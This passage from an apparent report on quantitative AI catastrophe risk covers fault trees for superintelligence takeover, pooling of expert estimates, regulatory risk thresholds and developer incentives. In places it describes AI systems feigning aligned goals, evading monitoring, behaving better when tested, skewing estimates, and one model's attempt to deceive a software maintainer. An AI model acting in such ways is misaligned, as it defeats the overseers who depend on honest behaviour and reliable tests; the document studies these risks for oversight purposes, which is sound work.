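The average probabilities of the two failures are still 0.5 and 0.3, but the risk rises from 9.2% to 12.9%. If containment has failed, there is an 80% chance that the developer is a hasty one, so the chance that its attempts at safe goals also failed is 42% rather than 30%. The example may still understate the risk, because it assumes that careful developers are as likely as hasty ones to build the AI first. If hasty developers build it first three times in four, the risk is 18.8%.

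Failures can also offset each other. Barrett and Baum point out that building a seed AI early might make takeoff slower and easier to contain, but leave less time for making its goals safe. Suppose half of the possible projects are early, with failure rates of 0.2 for containment and 0.5 for goals, and half are late, with rates of 0.8 and 0.1. The averages are again 0.5 and 0.3, but the risk is only 9%.

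Haste seems the more important influence in practice. Containment and training depend on the same managers, budget and deadlines, so a company that rushes one has a reason to rush the other. The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern, since OpenAI made mistakes in both, but one incident cannot show how strong the connection is across the industry.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Dung and Mai illustrate the extreme case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). If ten independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if whatever defeats one safeguard defeats them all, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

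Dung and Mai then checked seven methods of making AI safe against seven conditions under which they might fail. The three methods that developers can most easily add to their current training are learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three might fail under the same five conditions, including when an AI pretends to share its developer's goals. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it suggests that a developer could use three safety methods and have little more protection than from one.

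Organisations can create common causes too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a typical AI company that lets an agent write code for internal use. The company's policies set the agent's permissions, the standards its developers follow, the rules for reviewing code, and the thresholds at which monitors raise an alert. Under pressure to be productive, staff may grant more exceptions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review process while the amount of code grows. Each change may be reasonable by itself, but together they weaken every safeguard, so a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the rest.

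Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this happens at any company. An overseer with inside access could check fairly easily by counting the exceptions and seeing how old they are, comparing the volume of code with the number of reviewers, and asking who approved the last few relaxations of the rules.

Overseers should therefore examine the organisation as well as each safeguard. In the invented example, improving every developer's containment by a fifth lowers the risk from 12.9% to 10.3%. Making half of the hasty developers careful lowers it to 7.1%. A company's habits may be much harder to improve than its containment, but an overseer who inspects only containment would never consider changing the habits.

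### What the tree leaves out

The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that an AI gaining decisive power over humanity is not a catastrophe unless the AI then does something terrible. Many people would say that losing control of the future is already a catastrophe. Under their definition, the last three conditions are irrelevant, and the invented numbers give 36% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) instead of 9.2%. An overseer and a developer could therefore agree on every probability and still report very different risks because they define catastrophe differently.

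ASI-PATH also covers only scenarios in which AI takes over by gaining overwhelming power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2035, AI-generated propaganda, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unstable markets have eroded trust in institutions before an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. None of this requires a superintelligence, so a developer could meet every demand that follows from ASI-PATH and still contribute to the disaster.

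The scenario is as hypothetical as the takeover, and Kasirzadeh treats the two as complementary. An analyst could draw its ending as a fault tree, with an AND gate joining a weakened society and a shock. The weakening is harder to draw because the harms reinforce one another, and a fault tree has no natural way to show circular causes. For example, surveillance reduces trust, and a government that people no longer trust may respond with more surveillance.

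*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws separate paths for sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control and four other catastrophic risks. In the gradual path, capable AI spreads through the economy, replaces human workers and leaves people without a livelihood or much say over their lives. Chin points to a partial precedent in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe out almost $1 trillion in market value in under half an hour. The crash was sudden, but traders had taken years to hand so much of the market to algorithms.

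The fault tree in Barrett and Baum's chapter allows for people creating a superintelligence directly, but ASI-PATH includes only self-improvement. It also has no separate branch for someone stealing the weights, or for people using an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that models covering only some scenarios may give a lower bound on the total risk. The result is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included branches are not too high. A regulator who wants to prove that a system is safe enough needs an upper bound, which a tree with missing branches cannot provide.

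The strongest criticism of fault trees is that they encourage people to look for parts that break. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite Barrett and Baum's work and suggest that fault and event trees may be too simple on their own, because AI catastrophes would involve interactions between technical, economic and political factors. Among other methods, they recommend bow tie analysis, which maps an event's causes and consequences, along with the controls on each side. They also encourage companies to try system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines how controls can fail to have their intended effect.

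Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their model company. In one of their scenarios, staff order the shutdown of an AI agent, and the order works, but only after the agent has done harm. Nothing has broken, but the alert may have waited in a queue, or the company's procedure may have taken too long. A fault tree could include "the shutdown comes too late" if the analyst thought of it. With STPA, the analyst considers lateness for every order that anyone can give, so it is a good way to find missing branches.

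The newer methods have gaps too. One of them, which Carlucci and colleagues used to trace how safeguards weaken in ordinary work, assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. So it does not suit an AI that deliberately tries to evade monitoring, which is the kind of AI that ASI-PATH is about.

### Newer models of losing control

Recent work uses factors that are easier to measure. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It breaks these into 13 aspects, with tests for each. The three components correspond loosely to parts of ASI-PATH: motive to the AI's goals, capability to the power it might gain, and evasion to the failure of containment. With this framework, evaluators can test existing models instead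 of speculating about a future superintelligence. But it focuses on the AI's behaviour, so it would not distinguish between a hasty and a careful company running the same model.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers how the effects of losing control could spread through critical systems and how attempts to prevent or limit the damage might fail. ASI-PATH is of little use here because it treats catastrophe as certain once an undeterred superintelligence with unsafe goals has decisive power. For partial losses of control, a government would want an event tree that continues past the first failure and includes the government's emergency response.

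Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, can account for the hasty developers directly. The analyst adds an entry for the type of developer and connects it to both containment and goals, which produces 12.9% without further adjustment. But somebody has to estimate all these connections, and six conditions have 15 possible pairs, while ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, which they call "rarely justified". Standard Bayesian networks also cannot represent feedback loops, so they do not solve the problem of harms that reinforce one another.

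There is no agreement on which kind of model suits which AI risk. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several kinds, and argue that whether they give the same answer about which measures work best may matter more than whether they give the same estimate of the risk. Models do not always give the same answer about measures either. Chin's sudden path leads mainly to action at the developer, such as halting work as AI models approach dangerous levels of automated research. On the gradual path, the AI's abilities are largely what people want from it, so the main measures are managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still support themselves. A body with powers only over AI companies can do a great deal about the sudden path but much less about the gradual one.

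## Estimating the probabilities when experts disagree

To use a fault tree for a real decision, analysts have to replace the invented probabilities with estimates. They can count past cases for a few branches. For the rest, including nearly everything specific to superintelligence, they have to ask experts, who disagree widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference.

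### From evidence to a distribution

Barrett and Baum recommend writing an uncertain probability as a distribution, which shows how plausible each possible value is, instead of as a single figure. For an event that either happens or does not, analysts often use a beta distribution. They can describe it with two numbers, y and n, as though they had seen the event happen in y of n cases. "1 in 10" and "10 in 100" both average 10%, but the second distribution is much narrower because an expert who gives it claims to have ten times as much evidence.

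Updating the estimate then takes only addition. Suppose an expert thinks AI agents will exceed the limits of a hacking test in 3 runs out of 10. In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, they did so in 10 runs out of 122. Adding the counts gives 13 in 132, or 9.8%, so the expert's opinion has little effect. It should probably have more, because one model took nearly all of the out-of-scope actions, and the 122 runs therefore provide much less evidence than 122 independent cases would.

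An analyst with neither data nor opinions about a condition could treat every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. Barrett and Baum warn that the result is then sensitive to the structure of the model. Adding conditions that must all hold lowers the total risk, so three conditions at 50% each give a risk of 12.5%, and six give 1.6%.

Jackson and colleagues point out that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, show whether an AI has a capability but not how likely that capability is to cause harm. Incident reports give more direct evidence of harm, but developers tend to publicise successes more than failures. Experts therefore have to estimate the likelihood of harm themselves, and they too struggle without data to calibrate against. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may also give too much weight to a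 recent, high-profile failure. For example, a panel that met the week after the Hugging Face incident would probably have given different answers from one that met the week before.

### Questioning experts

Many published predictions about AI give a single date for a milestone. Barrett and Baum want experts to provide probability distributions instead, on questions their expertise covers. They also want models to include intermediate steps, so that people can check some of the forecasts before the final outcome occurs.

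Someone who builds AI may know which technical steps could lead to superintelligence but not be good at estimating how long they will take. Barrett and Baum therefore propose that AI experts shape the model, for example by listing the major steps, and that forecasting experts supply the parameters, such as the time and resources major technical developments typically need.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts in which participants can remain anonymous. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified version to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, then revise them. For each number, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the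 true value lies in that range.

People asked for a range may give one that is too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident contained the right answer. On a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow that no result could have fallen inside more than half of them. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises and have experienced forecasters probe the experts' reasoning.

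Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three and the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and cybersecurity has a long record of attacks to check numbers against, which superintelligence lacks. The method also starts from the level of risk without AI, and the researchers acknowledge that loss of control has no such baseline.

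Experts can spend up to a month of part-time work on a single risk model, so Murray and colleagues also tried having a language model play five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates followed a similar trend to those of one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues object that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being assessed. A more capable AI might even deliberately skew its answers. For a fault tree about AI with unsafe goals, it therefore seems better to use simulated experts only to suggest questions and arguments, and to have people estimate the probabilities.

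### Pooling their answers

When experts express their judgements as y cases in n, the basic way to combine them is to add all the y's and all the n's. This is the same arithmetic as updating a beta distribution with new cases. If some experts are more credible than others, the analyst multiplies both of an expert's numbers by a weight, w, before adding:

y′ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …  
n′ = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

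The pooled estimate is y′ divided by n′. Suppose an optimist says containment will fail in 1 case in 10, and a pessimist says 6 in 10. With equal weights, their estimates pool to 7 in 20, or 35%. Doubling the optimist's weight gives 8 in 30, or 27%.

Two experts who both said 3.5 in 10 would also pool to 7 in 20, with exactly the same distribution, so the result doesn't show whether the experts agreed. The pooled distribution has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 10 percentage points. If the analyst instead keeps the two differing opinions separate and gives each an even chance of being right, the average is still 35% but the standard deviation is 28 points, which is a much fairer measure of how uncertain the probability is.

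The rule also gives more weight to experts who are more confident. If the pessimist had said 60 in 100, the pooled figure would be 55%, although the pessimist would only be claiming more evidence for the same opinion. If both experts formed their views by reading the same papers, adding their cases counts the papers twice. Giving each expert a weight of one half avoids the double counting, because the average stays at 35% while the total falls to 10 cases.

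*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats a single probability distribution as the goal of questioning experts. Barrett and Baum, by contrast, would pool opinions only when experts share roughly the same basic assumptions, because pooling otherwise hides why they disagree. For example, an optimistic expert may assume a slow takeoff and a pessimistic one a fast takeoff. An overseer would then learn more from two estimates, one for each kind of takeoff, than from a pooled estimate of 35%.

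Experts can also mean different things by the same number. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the remaining 85% and 80% reflect ignorance, the experts' evidence for a catastrophe accumulates and their combined confidence is 32%. If the remainder reflects confidence that no catastrophe will occur, a common rule gives 4.2%, because both experts have provided strong evidence against one.

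Lohn therefore suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The remainder represents ignorance. A probability of 25% could come from someone with 25% of the evidence in favour and 75% against, or from someone with 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and no idea about the other 99.6%. Lohn concedes that these quantities may be no easier to estimate accurately than probabilities, and that the rules for combining them sometimes produce paradoxes. The questions are still worth asking, because they take almost no effort and an overseer should treat those two experts very differently.

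### Bostrom and Goertzel

Baum and colleagues used the ASI-PATH fault tree to model a published disagreement between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's arguments. They considered three points:

- **Noticing bad goals in time to contain the AI.** Bostrom worries about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first, because keeping up a web of lies is hard.
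- **Giving the AI safe goals.** Bostrom argues that human values are much harder to build into an AI than a simple goal such as counting grains of sand. Goertzel thinks an AI could learn them much as it learns other complicated things.
- **The AI changing its own goals.** Bostrom expects an AI to protect the goals it has, since it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on similar values, which people might find acceptable.

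Baum and colleagues estimated the probabilities implied by Goertzel's and Bostrom's arguments, without asking either man for his own figures. They then weighted the arguments by how convincing they found them. They set the other three conditions in the tree to 100% for convenience. The last column below uses their weighted figures for two conditions and changes the remaining one from Goertzel's value to Bostrom's.

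| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25% to 30% |
| Humans fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 18% to 42% |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 14% to 27% |

The risk of catastrophe is 51% with all of Bostrom's values and 10% with all of Goertzel's. The weights Baum and colleagues chose give 25%, and equal weights give 26%. The last two figures are close only because Baum and colleagues favoured Goertzel on two conditions and Bostrom on the other, and the effects happened to cancel.

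Even with equal weights, the answer can change depending on how the values are combined. The 26% comes from averaging the two men's values for each condition and then multiplying the averages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead picks one expert at random, takes every value from that expert, and repeats this many times. Here, that would give an average of 31%, halfway between 10% and 51%. This method seems better when experts hold consistent outlooks, because it doesn't combine one man's optimism about containment with the other's pessimism about goals.

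The biggest uncertainty is whether people can give an AI safe goals, which moves the total by 23 percentage points. Containment moves it by five, partly because Baum and colleagues counted only the disagreement over noticing bad goals, not other reasons why containment might fail. An overseer should therefore not conclude from the smaller figure that containment hardly matters.

They gave Goertzel's view of containment 90% of the weight, partly because the AI of 2017 was nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. That reason is weaker now that Mythos 5 has tried to deceive a software maintainer, although the attempt failed, which fits Goertzel's prediction that a deceptive AI would stumble. Splitting the weight evenly would raise the total risk only from 25% to 27%. A similar shift in the weights on safe goals would change the total much more.

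The same two conditions also affect how strictly to confine an AI. Bostrom proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated from the rest of the world. Goertzel preferred an open project, because an AI that interacts with more people may be less likely to develop unwanted goals. Using the weighted figures, if isolation cut the chance of containment failing from 51% to 40% but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 55% to 70%, the overall risk would not fall. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect, so they do not say how much confinement is best.

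### How AI forecasts have turned out

Nobody can check these probabilities against outcomes, because no such catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood models, which analysts can check against flood records. The closest substitute is to check how well people have predicted AI progress.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what had happened over the previous 18 months (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

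| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's own forecast of AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters on the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
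| AI researchers on when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Not every forecast was this far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. The clear exception was Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right to expect AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far.

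Many of the misses have the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong guess about the trend can make dozens of forecasts wrong, so the table is weaker evidence of general incompetence than it looks. But raising every estimate to compensate would be risky. Todd expected frontier AI revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, and now thinks that may be too high.

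The record counts against Barrett and Baum's proposal to leave all the parameters to forecasting experts. Superforecasters predicted AI capabilities less accurately than the AI experts they would have replaced. They might still do better on questions with a long history, such as how often organisations ignore their own safety procedures. Barrett and Baum also mention testing experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and giving more weight to those who do well. Each expert's past AI forecasts could serve the same purpose, though someone who was right about benchmarks may still be wrong about whether containment will fail.

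### Who chooses the experts

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies building it. They have information that outsiders lack, and often a financial interest in how regulators see the risk. Todd's results are a reason to listen to them about capabilities, but he did not score their judgement of danger. Their interests are different when they judge danger, because a company may attract investors by exaggerating its progress but may attract regulation by admitting to serious danger.

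The choice of panel can determine the result before anyone answers a question. Suppose developers' employees all estimate a probability of 10% and outsiders all estimate 60%. The average for a ten-member panel would rise from 25% with seven employees and three outsiders to 45% with three employees and seven outsiders, without anyone learning anything or changing their mind.

The overseer should therefore choose the panel by rules it publishes beforehand, and should report the estimates of employees and outsiders separately. Excluding employees would waste their knowledge, especially of how their company really works. The Delphi technique allows anonymity, which could help employees disagree with their employer, provided that the overseer knows who they are and can check their expertise.

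Overseers have biases too, and could pick a panel that supports a decision they have already made. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, so an overseer cannot avoid a biased choice by picking only experts who hold the mainstream view. It could instead recruit people who disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute did this with 22 forecasters and subject experts who held opposing views on whether AI threatens humanity. If people on both sides help to choose the panel and write the questions, neither side can easily dismiss the answers.

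### False precision

Critics object that numbers like these look far more precise than they are. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data could justify very detailed models, which may give a "false sense of accuracy". Multiplying six guesses produces another guess, and reporting it to one decimal place doesn't make it more accurate. Baum and colleagues warn that some of their own estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

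The usual reply is that a decision relies on some estimate anyway. A manager who approves a training run has judged the risk to be low enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a number. Words can also hide disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but two people can agree on "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. A numerical prediction is also much easier to test than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the damage stays flat, its makers have to review it.

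This reply justifies making an estimate, but not reporting it as a single figure. A range is often enough. Baum and colleagues argue that even Goertzel's 10% could warrant extensive government regulation, so a government that accepted their range could act without deciding whether Goertzel or Bostrom was right. But they also think 25% is probably too high, perhaps by orders of magnitude, so their estimates cannot support a decision that depends on whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%.

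## Turning a risk estimate into a decision to proceed, delay or stop

Two people can accept the same estimate of a risk and still disagree about what to do. If a developer and a regulator both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, one may want to proceed because of what superintelligence could achieve, and the other may want to stop. To get from an estimate to a decision, somebody has to choose which options to compare, what the decision should achieve, and which rule to use to pick the best one.

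### Three rules that can give three answers

A decision maker has endless options, including doing nothing, so Barrett and Baum suggest picking a few that each represent an important class. For superintelligence, they compare giving up development altogether, which they call relinquishment, with funding research into safety measures.

Major governments might be able to enforce relinquishment, which might greatly reduce the risk. But enforcement could be expensive, and the world would lose the benefits of superintelligence and of some narrower kinds of AI. Both drawbacks also make governments less likely to try. Safety research might reduce the risk for much less money, so Barrett and Baum think it could be more cost-effective.

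The table below adds a third option, a long delay, and uses invented numbers. It values a catastrophe at $600 trillion, the lowest published value for preventing human extinction that Barrett and Baum cite. The costs include lost benefits.

| Option | Remaining risk | Cost | Expected loss plus cost | Risk reduction per $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | None | $60 trillion | None |
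| Fund safety research | 8% | $0.1 trillion | $48.1 trillion | 20 points |
| Delay for years and fund research | 2% | $10 trillion | $22 trillion | 0.8 points |
| Give up superintelligence | 0.5% | $40 trillion | $43 trillion | 0.24 points |

Three common decision rules each pick a different option:

- Choose the lowest expected loss. The analyst multiplies the loss from a catastrophe by its probability and adds the cost of the option. The long delay wins.
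- Choose the most risk reduction per unit of cost. Safety research wins easily.
- Reject every option with a risk above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1%, only giving up superintelligence passes.

Safety research is the best value for money, but it leaves a risk eight times the threshold. The second rule suits a foundation, which has a limited budget and no power to stop anyone. It is a poor rule for a government that could order a delay, because it ignores how much risk remains. Once the research is funded, a delay costs another $9.9 trillion but lowers the expected loss from a catastrophe by $36 trillion. The delay is well worth its cost, even though each dollar spent on it achieves far less than each dollar spent on research.

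Barrett and Baum define cost-effectiveness analysis slightly differently, as a search for the cheapest way to reach a fixed objective. If the objective is a risk below 1%, the answer under their definition is also to give up superintelligence, because no cheaper option meets it. Choosing the cheapest option that meets a threshold is probably the most practical rule for an overseer, since it doesn't require putting a price on human extinction. But the threshold matters a great deal. In this example, insisting on 1% instead of accepting 2% raises the total in the fourth column by $21 trillion.

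### How nuclear power and aviation set thresholds

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In the other four industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard, whereas AI companies mostly govern themselves.

The details vary more than this suggests. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports on a survey of more than twenty nuclear regulators and technical safety organisations. Several of the figures concern core damage, an accident that damages the part of a reactor that holds the fuel. The last row of the table comes from guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

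| Activity | Figure | Who sets it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Regulator | Objective |
| Existing nuclear plants, Switzerland | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Law | Limit |
| Existing nuclear plants, Netherlands | Core damage: 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | Regulator | Limit |
| Nuclear power, Sweden | Core damage: from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Each operator | Objective |
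| Nuclear sites, United Kingdom | Death of a person off-site: 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per year | Regulator | Targets that inform decisions |
| Large aircraft, United States | Each catastrophic type of failure: about 1 in a billion per flight hour | Regulator | Guidance on meeting a binding rule |

The same number can have very different effects as a limit than as an objective. Behrens and Özcan say operators have to demonstrate that they meet the American core damage figure, but Gordon and colleagues list it as an objective. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners decided in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain to use such figures as licensing requirements. They wanted staff to use the figures to judge whether the regulations as a whole were good enough. A plant could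 then get its licence by following the regulations, and an inspector can check whether it does.

The NRC based its main goals on risks that people already live with. The risk that a reactor accident quickly kills someone living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. That limit is about 5 in 10 million per year. The NRC's advisers recommended numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and the commissioners adopted the final policy in 1986, after a two-year trial. The NRC had years of experience with working reactors and a major risk study to build on. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, AI regulators will have less time than the seven years the NRC took.

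During the trial, the NRC also compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefit, valued at $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation avoided (one rem, a unit of dose, received by one person). The NRC dropped this figure from the final policy. The advisers had worried that cost-benefit analysis would become the major factor in safety decisions instead of one consideration among several. The NRC still weighs costs and benefits when it considers new rules.

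Britain's nuclear regulation combines risk thresholds with a judgement about cost. New nuclear sites should meet the looser of the two figures in the table. Once the risk is below the stricter figure, the regulator will generally not spend resources seeking improvements. Between the two figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit. An AI regulator could copy this approach without settling on a single correct number.

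In aviation, the regulator sets a limit on the total risk and divides it among the possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all of an aircraft's systems combined is less than one accident in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed one hundredth of the total. An overseer of AI needs to do the same, because a developer that keeps each of ten independent paths to catastrophe at 1% still has a total risk of 9.6%.

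The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and that a low risk estimate is generally not sufficient proof on its own because the analysis is uncertain. For some equipment, such as emergency exits and lighting, the FAA considers the probability of the relevant accidents impossible to determine, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

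That last approach may suit superintelligence better than a numerical threshold, at least for the parts of the fault tree that nobody can estimate well. A regulator could require two independent ways to shut down an agent and watch the developer test both. An AI that deliberately evades monitoring is more like a saboteur than a faulty valve, and the NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

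Existing thresholds also do not extend usefully to extinction. According to Gordon and colleagues, the Dutch limit for a nuclear accident that kills *n* people is 1 in 1,000 per year, divided by *n*². For 100 deaths, that is 1 in 10 million. For 8 billion, it is about 1 in 64 billion trillion, and no developer could demonstrate a risk that low. The Dutch regulator never meant the formula to cover extinction, so someone would have to choose a new threshold for it.

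Companies can help write the standard they must meet while the regulator keeps the power to reject it. An optional new US licensing process for reactors took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*). Applicants propose their own risk measures and the levels they will meet (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), but the measures must be acceptable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). This could work for AI, where developers know their systems best, but only if the regulator has enough expertise to recognise a bad proposal.

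Ziosi and colleagues explain that AI developers mostly act when a model reaches a certain level of capability, such as being able to help with a cyberattack, rather than when harm reaches a certain probability. Capability is easier to test, but all three decision rules need a probability of harm. Some developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their competitors' models. If each new model may add a tenth to the risk of the one before, ten models in a row can raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level without any of them breaking the rule.

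Whatever the threshold, an overseer has to decide how to compare an uncertain estimate with it. The NRC uses the mean but also wants to understand the uncertainties behind it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should add a safety margin to cover weak tests, failed safeguards and later improvements in the model. If estimates could be ten times too low, a developer would need an estimate of 0.1% or lower to meet a threshold of 1%. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out this margin.

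### What better information is worth

A decision maker who is unsure can sometimes learn more before choosing. Barrett and Baum recommend estimating the value of information, which is how much resolving an uncertainty first would improve the decision on average. Information has value only if it could change the decision.

Suppose a safety measure has a 10% chance of failing. If the developer proceeds, the loss is 1,000 if the measure fails and zero if it works. Delay costs 50 either way. (The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars.) Proceeding has an expected loss of 100 (0.1 × 1,000), so delay is better. Proceeding would be better only if the chance of failure were below 5%.

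If someone could find out for certain whether the measure will fail, they would delay in the 10% of cases where it will, losing 50, and proceed in the rest, losing nothing. The expected loss would fall from 50 to 5 (0.1 × 50), so perfect information is worth 45. No real study can do better than perfect information, so research on the question is worth at most 45.

A real test makes mistakes. Suppose one catches 80% of failures but also gives a false warning for 10% of the measures that work.

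| Test result | How often | Chance of failure after this result | Better choice | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 17% | 47% | Delay | 8.5 (0.17 × 50) |
| No warning | 83% | 2.4% | Proceed | 20 (0.02 × 1,000) |

The expected loss is 28.5, so the test is worth 21.5. If running it adds a loss of more than that, including the loss from the time it takes, it would be better to delay without testing. Staff would be wrong to ignore warnings, even though more than half are false, because proceeding after a warning has an expected loss of about 470.

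A somewhat worse test that caught only half of the failures would have no value for this decision, because the chance of failure after a clean result would still be 5.8% and delay would be the better choice whatever the test showed. A test could miss that many failures if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Before relying on an evaluation, an overseer should therefore ask the developer which result would have changed its plans. If no result would have, the evaluation has no value for that decision, though it may still help with later ones.

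### Why a developer may proceed when society would delay

So far the example has counted everyone's losses. Suppose the developer would bear only 100 of the 1,000 lost if the measure fails, because the rest falls on people outside the company, but would bear the whole cost of a delay. Its expected loss is then 10 from proceeding and 50 from waiting, so it proceeds, although society would be better off if it waited.

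The developer would proceed if it thought the chance of failure was below 50%, whereas society's cut-off is 5%. It would also have no reason to pay for the test, because even after a warning its expected loss from proceeding would be 47, less than the cost of delay. Perfect information would be worth 5 to the developer and 45 to society. A company in this position will tend to buy too little testing and ignore some warnings, even if its staff are honest and their estimates are right.

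This is the central argument for giving somebody outside the company authority over the decision. The developer and society can agree on every probability and still prefer different options, so better risk analysis doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Making developers pay for more of the harm would narrow the gap. In the example, a developer that bore slightly more than 106 of the 1,000 would delay after a warning, and one that bore more than 500 would delay even without a test. Legal liability could close much of the gap for accidents of moderate size. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so for the worst outcomes somebody has to be able to intervene before the developer decides.

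A developer's staff would die in a global catastrophe too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of the total loss. Many of them also care about other people, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back work over safety concerns in 2026. In terms of the example, such a company acts as though it bears more than 100. Outsiders can't easily tell how much more, or whether it will still do so when money is short.

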